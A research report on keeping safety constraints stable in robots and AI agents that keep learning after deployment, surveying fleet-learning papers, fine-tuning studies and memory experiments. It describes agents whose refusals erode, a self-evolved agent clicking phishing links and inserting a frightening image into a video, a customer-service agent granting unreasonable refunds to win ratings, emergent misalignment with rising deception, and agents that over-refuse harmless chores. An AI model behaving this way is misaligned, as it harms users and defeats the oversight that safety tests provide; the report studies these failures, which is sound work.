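# Keeping values stable in robots that keep learning after deployment

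## What a robot that keeps learning is, and what should stay fixed

Most robots stop learning before they reach a customer. Engineers train, test and freeze the controller, and the robot behaves the same way until the company sends a new version. A robot that keeps learning continues to change after release, using task outcomes, corrections from people, ratings and stored records of earlier events. *Continual learning* means learning from a stream of new experience without retraining from scratch, and *online learning* means doing this while the system is in use. *Fleet learning* pools the experience of many robots to update one shared controller.

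The learning that makes such a robot better at its chores can also weaken limits that its makers trained into it, such as slowing down near people or refusing a harmful order. In this report, a robot's *values* are those limits and the priorities it shows when goals conflict. The word describes how the robot behaves, whether or not it has inner experience.

### One experience, from camera to changed behavior

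A household robot might carry glasses from the dinner table to the kitchen. It receives images from its cameras, position readings from its joints, and text instructions from its owner. A learned function called a *policy* turns these inputs into movement. In many current systems the policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained model that controls the robot directly from camera images and written instructions. It typically produces about a second of motion at a time, then takes in new images before producing the next. Its output depends on its *weights*, the (often billions of) numbers that training adjusts.

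Suppose the maker trained the robot to slow down whenever a person is within reach. This is a *trained constraint*. The behavior comes from the robot's weights, not from a line of code, and it lasts only as long as the weights keep producing it.

Now a child walks past. The robot slows and delivers the glasses after the time limit, and the log records a failure. The next evening the child walks past again, the robot happens to slow a little less, and the log records a success. That record is the *reward*, the number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that movements like the second evening's become slightly more likely. One adjustment has almost no visible effect, but after a few hundred evenings the robot may barely slow down at all, although nobody asked for that and the reward did not take the child into account. Engineers call this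 kind of change *drift* and measure it against a *reference version*, the last version that passed a full evaluation.

The robot can also lose the constraint without a child being involved. If it spends a month learning to load a dishwasher, that training may overwrite weights that the slowing depended on. Losing earlier learned behavior because of new training is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that safety training and ordinary skills share the same weights in language models, and nothing protects one from changes to the other. Vision-language-action models are built the same way, so the same should be true of them.

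### Where the lesson lands

The robot can store information from its evening with the child in the policy's weights, in a small module that engineers add beside the policy, or in a *memory store*. A memory store is a set of saved records or lessons that the system retrieves later without changing its weights.

| Where learning lands | How fast it changes | Can a person read it? | How easily can someone reverse it? |
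|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hours of pooled robot experience; under a minute to send out | No | Restoring an old copy is easy, removing one lesson is not |
| Small added module | Tens of practice runs | No, but engineers can log and cap its output | Easily, by switching the module off |
| Memory store | At the next retrieval | Yes, if the entries are text | Easily, by deleting the entry, if someone finds it |

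Changes to a robot's weights are hard to undo because a single update shifts many of them slightly, and later updates build on the result. A company that kept last month's copy can restore it, but then loses everything the robot has learned since. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts deleting a harmful document from a memory with operating on the model itself, which it likens to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do reliably.

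A robot can keep learning through an added module while its original policy stays unchanged. One design, RLT, freezes a vision-language-action model and trains a small network to slightly adjust each movement the frozen model proposes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used RLT as a comparison method and capped the adjustments. On a phone-charging task, only the seven joints of the right arm could deviate, and only by a fixed amount; the left arm and both grippers followed the frozen model exactly. Training took between 30 and 100 practice runs on one robot. RLT's final success rate was on average 12.3 percentage points below that of the paper's own method, but RLT also learned from one robot instead of a fleet, so the gap doesn't measure how much confining the learning this way lowers performance.

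Memory is the easiest of the three to inspect, at least while it is small. An entry such as "The owner keeps wine glasses on the left shelf" is harmless. "The owner gets annoyed when I slow down in the hallway" is less harmless, and anyone who opens the file can see it. Among tens of thousands of entries, someone has to know to look for it.

### Two fleets that learn on the job

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy across eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four (brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making juice and packing shoes) took three to five minutes per attempt. The team first trained the policy on about 650 hours of recorded data, a third of it failures, and then let the fleet learn for four hours, collecting roughly 60 robot-hours of new experience.

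Each robot runs the current policy until the attempt succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A human operator can take over along the way. The attempt then receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and the recording goes to a central computer, typically within 41 seconds. There a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given movement in a given situation. The policy update aims at this target:

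$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here *s* is what the robot senses plus its instruction, *a* is a one-second burst of movement, and π_β is the policy learned by imitating human demonstrations, which stays fixed throughout. *Q* is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how cautiously the update follows it. The new policy is π_β adjusted to make movements the critic rates highly more likely. Online learning changes only the part of the model that generates movement and leaves the part that interprets images and language frozen. In the household example, that would help preserve the robot's ability to recognize a child. It would do much less to keep the arm's speed from changing, because the part that generates movement is still learning.

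Every 50 training steps, the central computer sends the new policy to all the robots, which usually receive it within 40 seconds and load it between attempts. The published algorithm does not test the new policy during this update.

The average score rose from 0.76 for imitation alone to 0.88 after training on the recorded data and 0.95 after the online phase. The 0.95 combines success rates for the grocery tasks with partial credit per step for the long ones.

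*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) comes from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI. AgiBot researchers also worked on Learning While Deploying, and both projects used AgiBot robots, so the two best examples of fleet learning share a manufacturer. The newer project's method, Collective Experience Learning, used up to 96 robots and trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a shirt, plugging in a charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box.

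Human demonstrations and corrections produce the starting policy. After that, people stop demonstrating and correcting, and an operator only marks each of the robots' attempts as a success or a failure and resets the scene. Successful recordings go into a shared pool. For each failed attempt, the algorithm takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the pool for the ten successful runs that contain the most similar moment, judged by camera images and joint positions. The matching stretches of those runs then appear more often in the training data. The policy therefore imitates only successes, and trains more on the situations where robots have been failing. The robots receive a new version of the policy every 500 training steps.

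The team tested each final policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. Success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. On phone packing, 96 robots raised the rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

With only eight robots, learning made the policy worse on two tasks. With 16 robots on phone packing, the team switched off the failure-guided search and trained the policy on an even sample of the fleet's own successes, and its success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Sending out new versions every 100 steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%. So a fleet that copies only its own successes can become less successful, even though success is what its labels measure.

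### What the two fleets did not measure

Both systems are trained on a task outcome scored 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *Learning from Fleet Experience* defines its objective as the expected value of this score, and *Learning While Deploying* uses it as the reward. Neither paper reports a *violation rate*, the share of relevant trials in which the robot breaks a constraint.

Wang and colleagues concede this in their limitations, writing that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety". When an operator takes over, the framework adds the takeover to the training data as ordinary experience and gives it the same final label as everything else. An attempt can therefore count as a full success even if a person had to seize control.

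Their reward also favors speed. It is multiplied by 0.9999 for every control step before success, at 30 steps a second, so at the start of an attempt, a success after three minutes is worth about 0.58 and one after five minutes about 0.41. Long tasks took nearly 24 seconds less on average than with the imitation-trained policy, which the team attributes to fewer hesitations and retries. That is an improvement for making tea, but when a child is in the kitchen, some hesitations happen because the robot is following the constraint, and the reward is reduced by them as by any other delay.

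The scoring rules for Collective Experience Learning count a few physical faults as failures. A robot fails the flower task if it knocks over the vase or shifts it by more than two centimeters, and it fails the stool task if it pokes the table. These rules are meant to protect the task, and the team includes the faults in the success rate instead of counting them separately. But in three of the tasks, a robot also fails if it makes no real progress for more than eight seconds, so it would fail if it stopped for ten seconds to let someone pass. Operators monitored safety by eye during the 96-robot run, but their monitoring was not part of the learning signal.

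The experiments were not designed to test whether either fleet became less safe, so a 95% or 99% success rate is not evidence either way.

### Why people want it anyway

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) makes the fullest case for learning after deployment. The paper is about reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn from reward. According to the paper, most deployed systems of this kind are trained once and then fixed, while the world around them changes in four ways. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Conditions also change on their own, as when seasons change or joints wear. The people in charge change their goals, including their safety rules. Finally, situations arise that no finite training phase contained.

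They support this with a small simulation in which a pendulum's joint slowly rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while the learning one keeps performing. They also cite commercial cases, including the coding tool Cursor and the ride company Lyft. Lyft's continually learning system for matching drivers to riders brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. In a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) adds personalization and the cost of retraining from scratch as reasons for continual learning.

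Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to deployments where a trustworthy reward signal keeps arriving, a condition that household robots meet poorly. They give the example of a Roomba, which instruments can score on everything it does in a factory, but which gets feedback that is "sporadic at best" in a home. They also answer the objection that a fixed, well-tested policy is safer, replying that fixed policies either degrade or need people to step in, and that both carry risks. They are right that a fixed policy has risks, since a robot with worn brakes may need to relearn how to stop in time. But it doesn't follow that a system learning from task reward will preserve a limit that the reward leaves out. The rusting pendulum isn't evidence that it will, because it had no such limit.

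### What is on sale in late 2026

Commercial practice is well behind the two fleets. Counterpoint Research estimates that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. Shipment counts don't measure how many of these robots learn after delivery.

The best-documented case in homes is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, with first deliveries to private US customers scheduled for 2026, according to heise. The Robot Report describes how the owner can book a remote operator to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know, and the robot learns from the session. Its abilities are meant to grow with each software update. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* presents the early buyers as people who help train the next generation.

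1X offers fleet learning at the pace of software releases. The company collects experience from robots in homes and sends back a new version of the software. Unlike a robot whose weights change in the owner's home, this arrangement allows a full test before each release. Similarly, Amazon trained a traffic model for its warehouse robots on records of inventory movement from its own sites, and expects the model to keep improving.

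Other home robots are still in trials. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. So pooled learning under company control is in commercial use, but learning on the device itself looks rare. The Oxford group likewise wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for the largest language models.

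### What should stay fixed, and why a test result expires

As the worn brakes show, a robot may have to change its weights to keep stopping at the same distance from a child, so its behavior should stay fixed rather than its weights. That behavior should not depend on irrelevant circumstances, such as whether the robot is carrying glasses or laundry, or whether it is in its first or fortieth week of service. In Chan's comparable example from driving, a self-driving car has to keep up with traffic laws as they change over the years, but at any given time it should obey them at night as it does by day.

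Owners and regulators will sometimes have good reason to revise a fixed limit. Someone should decide on the change, and it should then be tested. It should never be a side effect of the robot learning to clear tables faster. Other behavior can change freely, such as the robot's route to the kitchen or its grip on a wine glass. Some limits need not depend on learned behavior. For example, 1X promises "no-go" zones that NEO will never enter. If a separate program checks each planned path against a map, that check will still work after the policy's weights are updated, whereas an update could undo a learned habit of avoiding the bedroom.

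For limits that do depend on the weights, a safety test applies only to the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers a government institute that receives a model, tests it and writes a report. The report is useful because the tested model is the one that ships. If the model learns in use, it soon differs from the tested version and keeps changing, so the report no longer describes the model people are using. The group gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who push back against a refusal often turn out to have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. The group explains how a report could go out of date but does not measure how quickly this happens in practice.

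Chan raises two problems with the obvious remedy of repeating the test after every update: current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and a system that keeps learning while people test it may adapt to the tests. The fleet experiments give a sense of how long testing takes. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 120 trials on two robots working in parallel take two to three hours, not counting the time to reset the table. That tests one version on one task and doesn't measure safety. The whole online phase of Learning While Deploying lasted four hours, with a new policy going out every 50 training steps.

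## How new training weakens an old constraint

Learning a new skill can damage a robot's trained constraints because both depend on the same weights. Researchers have measured this damage almost entirely in language models rather than robots.

### What the gradient leaves out

Let θ stand for all the weights of the household robot. Training defines a *loss* L(θ), a number that is low when the robot does well at the new task. Each update moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

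$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Suppose engineers also wrote down a second loss, C(θ), which is low when the robot slows down near people. One update changes it by approximately

$$\Delta C \approx -\eta\,\nabla C(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

Learning the task improves the slowing if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. The algorithm never computes ∇C, because C is not part of its objective. A harmful update therefore does not show up in the task loss, and nothing in the next update corrects the damage to the slowing.

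In a model with billions of weights, one might hope that the two gradients would hardly ever interact, since random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance. They start from a version that already satisfies the constraint as well as it can. At that point ∇C is zero, and the damage from moving the weights by Δθ is approximately

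$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the relevant responses change when the weights move in each direction. Most directions hardly matter. A few matter a great deal, and even a short step along one of those does damage.

Training on an unrelated task may well begin perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the task's gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

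$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where g is the task gradient at the start and ∇g describes how it turns along the way. The first term misses the sensitive directions. The second may not, and then movement into them grows with t². Damage grows with the square of that movement, so with t⁴: doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about sixteen. A model could look safe for a while and then seem to fail suddenly, with no change in the training.

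The theorem assumes that the path bends toward the sensitive directions, but Springer and colleagues found that measuring this bending in a real model would take too much computation. They instead measured how much the finished updates overlapped with those directions. In two small language models, all seven training sets they tried made answers to harmful requests worse, including a set of 100 grade-school math problems. More overlap mostly went with more harm when training changed all the weights, but the relationship was unclear with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

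### A hundred harmless examples

Researchers usually trace this problem to Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). *Fine-tuning* means further training of an already trained model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi's group with showing that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise safety. Qi's group also established that harmless data can weaken refusals.

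*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects in recent work. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of two publicly downloadable language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This took about 25 updates at their settings. On a standard set of harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Versions given extra safety training beforehand started at 0% but still ended up between 59.6% and 85.7%. General knowledge suffered less, though Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

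Discarding the examples whose gradients conflict with safety did not prevent this in tests by Guo and colleagues. They used two published methods to select the 100 least conflicting examples, and Llama's unsafe rate was still between 52.7% and 70.6%.

However, when the team examined the damaged model layer by layer, they found that the internal signal for refusing still rose as before, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe version into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin in favor of refusing. Fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%. So a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. If robots work the same way, showing that a policy still recognizes a child is weak evidence that the arm will slow down.

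The damage from harmless data seems to depend heavily on the training settings. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on 100 examples from Dolly, another public instruction set, and got unsafe rates of 66.9% and 73.6%. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 random Dolly examples, thirty times as many, and got only 9.8% and 12.7%. Guo's group used a learning rate two and a half times as high and made more passes over the data, and the two groups scored their models on different harmful requests, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered most. The figure of 75% after 100 examples is better read as a possible result than a typical one.

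To find which harmless examples make a model less safe, Bach and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples by the size of the gradient each one produces, which is large when the model's usual answer is far from the target answer. Training on the top 20% raised Llama's unsafe rate from 3.2% to 15.1%, while training on the 20% nearest the median raised it only to 4.9%. The large-gradient examples often had short answers to prompts the model would normally answer at length. Training on them also moved the model back toward its behavior before safety training.

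The household robot usually goes slowly past children, so the training example that most contradicts this constraint, a recording of a fast delivery past a child, might also produce the largest update.

### Models that set their own lessons

People chose the training data in those experiments, whereas a robot that learns in use produces most of its own. The closest equivalent for language models is self-training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared several self-trained systems with the versions they started from.

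One method, Absolute-Zero, has a language model invent programming problems and then solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. In four models trained this way, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models among them showed a much larger drop on requests to write malware. They refused just under a third of these requests before self-training, and 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. A plausible reason is that their training rewarded working code but never rewarded refusals.

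To find out when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran the method on two 7B models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. Safety trended downward over the run. They describe the loss as gradual and cumulative, unlike the sudden collapse they saw in an agent that learned through its memory. An engineer who compared each of the twenty versions only with the previous one might have approved them all.

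However, two of the four Absolute-Zero models began as base models, which have not had the usual safety training, and all four gave unsafe responses to about a third of HarmBench before the new training. The result is therefore better evidence about weakly established habits than about a firmly trained constraint. But the team also tested an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has standard safety training, and its safety score declined as well.

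Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and which sets itself harder tasks as it improves. They gave it 140 risky tasks, and it completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of them before self-training and 55.3% after. On phishing websites, where the original agent tended to avoid clicking, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The retrained agent also stopped refusing some harmful instructions. In one case, it started editing a video to insert a horrific picture and frighten viewers.

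The phishing figure is imprecise because the 140 tasks are divided among ten categories, so a few cases can change a category's rate considerably. However, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and stayed at zero on social media tasks.

The team found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Guo and colleagues restored safety much more fully with ten examples, perhaps because their models originally had strong refusals to recover.

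### Which kind of training, and which behavior

Most of this work measures refusals, but new training could also weaken a model's other constraints. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues adapted four language models (Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) to math problems and to programming. They tested 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

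They compared three ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The third method is supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for answering differently from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

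Supervised fine-tuning changed the measured behaviors by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted under supervised fine-tuning and three under reinforcement learning. The largest drop under supervised fine-tuning was 26 points. Safety, factuality and *controllability* (a group that includes accepting correction and not seeking power) were among the areas that changed most. The shifts were improvements about as often as losses, so "erosion" is a slightly misleading word for the overall pattern. All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting manipulative prompts and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up far more facts.

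In the two models where the team varied the strength of the KL penalty, the strongest setting cut average drift from 4.7 points to 2.3. The penalty keeps the model close to its old behavior, so it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

Drift under supervised training started early. Qwen2.5 3B's score for following formatting and content instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint of its math training and by 11.8 points at the end. Flattery sometimes changed early too, but then partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping training early is unlikely to prevent drift, because much of it can occur by the time the model has learned the task.

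For seven of the behaviors, they also measured how far apart the model's internal states were for contrasting examples, such as flattering and non-flattering replies. Supervised training moved several of these pairs closer together, while reinforcement learning mostly left them unchanged. The size of the internal change correlated with the change in behavior, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 in strength (0.81 for refusal). Internal states kept moving away from those of the original model even while some test scores recovered, so a model that passes a test again may not have returned to its reference version.

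The reinforcement learning result is the best evidence that constraints can survive new training, and it matters for robots because many of them learn from reward. But it may not carry over to them, because a reward for correct math gives a model no reason to start helping with harmful requests, while a reward for fast deliveries discourages a robot from slowing down for a child. Elcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which flawed rewards produced flattery and deception. Their reinforcement runs also used a KL term to keep the model close to its starting version, which may explain some of the stability. Absolute-Zero's models became less safe even though it also rewards checked answers.

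The two robot fleets described earlier are trained differently. Collective Experience Learning imitates successful recordings, a form of supervised training. Learning While Deploying uses reward but keeps the new policy close to a fixed one, so it is more like the arrangement that drifted least. However, that fixed policy imitates human demonstrations, so staying close to it can preserve slowing near people only if the demonstrators slowed down.

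### When a narrow lesson spreads

The training data in the cases above was harmless. Data with one narrow flaw can cause a different effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model's conduct changes broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. Operators could unintentionally give a robot fleet narrowly flawed data, for instance by marking runs as successful when the robot had brushed past a person. Whether a robot would then become careless in other ways is an open question.

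The effect looks less regular in replications than it first did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November benchmark of eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, also found large differences in susceptibility but no clear link to size. Deception increased more consistently than other bad behaviors. Some models with a low overall rate of misalignment had still changed a great deal in particular behaviors, so a single violation rate can miss important changes.

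*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports emergent misalignment that was sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair should also be checked for a length effect, since refusals are usually much shorter than answers.

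### What robot experiments add

The direct experiment would be to measure how often a vision-language model refuses dangerous requests, train it to control a robot, and measure again. No published test seems to do exactly this.

The closest evidence comes from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in whether it is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a physical arm, one model completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones. When handing objects to a soft mannequin that stood in for a baby, it succeeded 89% of the time with safe objects and 82% with dangerous ones.

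Nobody had shown that the policies would refuse anything to begin with, so this isn't evidence of a lost constraint. Early in training they rarely completed any tasks, dangerous or safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to move may suppress or bypass knowledge of danger that the underlying model already has. They point out that a vision-language model could recognize many of the hazards, but that model was a separate judge and not part of the policies. Their suggestion is reasonable but still untested.

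In the same experiment, the team added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot backed away from a dangerous instruction. Dangerous completions on the physical arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and performance on safe tasks held up. So engineers can train a refusal into a robot policy, at least for hazards that appear in training. Nobody has yet reported whether that refusal lasts through another month of training on an ordinary task, such as loading dishwashers.

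Measuring such a loss would require counting near misses as well as completed accidents, and testing from more than one starting position. In simulation, the model used on the physical arm completed 33% of dangerous tasks but reached a nearly irreversible point in 61%, so counting only completed accidents would have missed almost half of the runs that reached that point. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), several policies avoided a prohibited task when they began from the usual starting position but finished it when they took over partway through, with the bottle already in the gripper.

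## How learned associations and memories override a constraint

In the cases so far, systems lost their constraints when further training changed their weights. A robot can also lose a constraint by learning to expect something, such as praise, after its own actions, or through the records it keeps of earlier jobs. Stored records can have this effect without any change to the weights.

### Praise for skipping a pause

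*Associative learning* strengthens the link between a cue or action and whatever tends to follow it. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the best-known rule in 1949: a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model that adds expectations. In its simplest form, a link of strength V changes after each trial by

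$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where λ is what actually happened (1 for praise, 0 for no praise) and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*. A surprising outcome changes the link a lot, and a fully expected one leaves it alone.

Suppose a household robot should pause for two seconds before it passes anyone in the hallway. Now and then it notices a person too late and skips the pause, and the owner, glad to get the coffee sooner, says "well done". With a learning rate of 0.1, each praised skip closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n of them

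$$V_n = 1 - 0.9^n$$

The link reaches 0.65 after 10 praised skips and 0.90 after 22. Suppose also that the trained habit of pausing has a fixed strength of 0.8, and that the robot follows whichever is stronger. Until the link passes 0.8, on the 16th praised skip, the robot pauses whenever it sees someone in time, and an observer would notice very little. After that it stops pausing, which shows how steady learning can produce a sudden change in behavior.

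The owner probably meant to praise the speed, but what the robot learns from "well done" depends on its history. In the full model, the prediction error is λ minus the combined strength of all the cues present, so a fast arrival and a skipped pause that always occur together split the credit. With equal learning rates, each ends up with a strength of 0.5. But if the robot had already learned that fast arrivals bring praise, the skipped pause would gain almost nothing, because the robot would already expect the praise.

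Many robots that learn from reward use relatives of this rule. The critic in Learning While Deploying, for example, learns by reducing the error in its reward estimates. Researchers have also built small robots and simulated walkers that learn by Hebbian rules, but mainly to study navigation and recovery from damage. Those studies are little help in judging whether a safety constraint would last.

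### Why a correction may not hold

Suppose the owner notices the problem and stops praising the skips. Each unpraised skip now shrinks the link by a tenth. Two of them bring it from 0.90 down to 0.73, and the robot pauses again. Three more praised skips would undo this apparent correction. After 22 unpraised skips, the link would be down to 0.09, and according to the model, little of it would be left to come back.

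Ivan Pavlov found that a dog's extinguished response partly returned after a rest (*spontaneous recovery*). Mark Bouton and other psychologists later showed that place matters too. In a typical experiment, a rat learns in one chamber that a tone means a shock, then hears the tone without shocks in a second chamber until it stops freezing. Back in the first chamber, it freezes at the tone again (*renewal*). The usual explanation is that extinction leaves much of the first lesson in place and adds a second one, which works best in the setting where the animal learned it. The Rescorla-Wagner model can't represent this well, because it stores only one number for the strength of each association.

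By analogy, a robot that engineers have corrected in a test kitchen might start skipping the pause again in its owner's hallway, or after a few weeks of other learning. Engineers therefore have reason to test a correction in a second place and again later. The analogy doesn't show that robots relapse, because the evidence comes from rats rather than neural networks. The robot policies that avoided a prohibited task only from their usual starting position fit the analogy, although nobody had first taught them the bad habit and then corrected it.

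### A single well-rated refund

A language agent with a memory store can form an association much faster, because it can infer a rule from a single record. Shao and colleagues, whose self-training experiments are covered above, also ran several experiments in which the weights stayed fixed and only the memory grew.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B worked on a standard set of real software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. When it was later asked for malicious code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. It successfully produced harmful code for 0.6% of requests without them and 20.6% with them, so with the strategies it neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases. The strategies came from fixing bugs, and nothing in the account suggests that they concerned malicious code.

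Another experiment is closer to the case of the praised robot. An agent built on Qwen2.5 72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and stored its actions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, the team gave it ten test queries. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

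With a learning rate of 0.1, one refund could have moved a link by at most 0.1. The Absolute-Zero models, which learned through their weights, also became less safe gradually. A stored record, by contrast, enters the prompt whole the next time the agent retrieves it, and the model can apply its lesson to every later customer.

That account of the collapse is plausible, but it rests on one simulated run. Each check used only ten queries, so one query counts for ten percentage points, and the checks were ten rounds apart. The hallway example also shows that gradual learning can look sudden once it crosses a threshold. Deleting the refund from the memory and repeating the later rounds would be a good test of whether that record was responsible.

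### The February 2026 repeat

To compare more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without a history, but in more than 60% of cases with one, leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the people involved. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

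Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated this test on 11 newer models. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the replication isn't independent. It also left out the malicious-code experiment and the 100-round run. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never failed. The other ten did as follows:

| Area | Failure rate without a history | Failure rate with a history |
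|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

With a misleading history, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. The sales figures are weak evidence about memory because the ten models often failed there without any history, while the customer service figures are much clearer. Claude's result shows that a model can read the same misleading records without following them, though the experiment doesn't show why. All the histories were written to tempt the models, so these rates measure how easily a bad record can mislead them, not how often ordinary use produces one.

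### Memories of harmless chores

A memory can weaken a constraint even if it contains no examples of harmful behavior. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated household, the nearest setting to a home robot in this line of work. Seven language models planned chores and stored experience from harmless tasks only. The researchers then gave them dangerous instructions, and all seven carried out more of these instructions with the stored experience than without it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading history, rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

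A longer prompt can weaken a model's attention to its instructions, so the team also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 27.9% of the dangerous instructions with the memories, 23.4% with the extra instructions, and 21.2% with neither. The extra instructions had little effect on most of the models tested this way, which suggests that the content of the memories, rather than their length, caused most of the increase.

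Zhao and colleagues then read through cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe. Many of the stored lessons described how to do something, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside, but not when to stop. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it could now complete an instruction it had previously failed to carry out. Because those earlier failures came from a lack of competence rather than a constraint, the real erosion is probably smaller than the headline figures. The same applies to HazardArena, where policies completed more dangerous tasks as they became more skilled.

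Adding records of refusals to the memory kept the rate of unsafe actions down, but the agents also refused harmless tasks. In the household example, a robot that remembers refusing many times to handle a knife may stop chopping vegetables.

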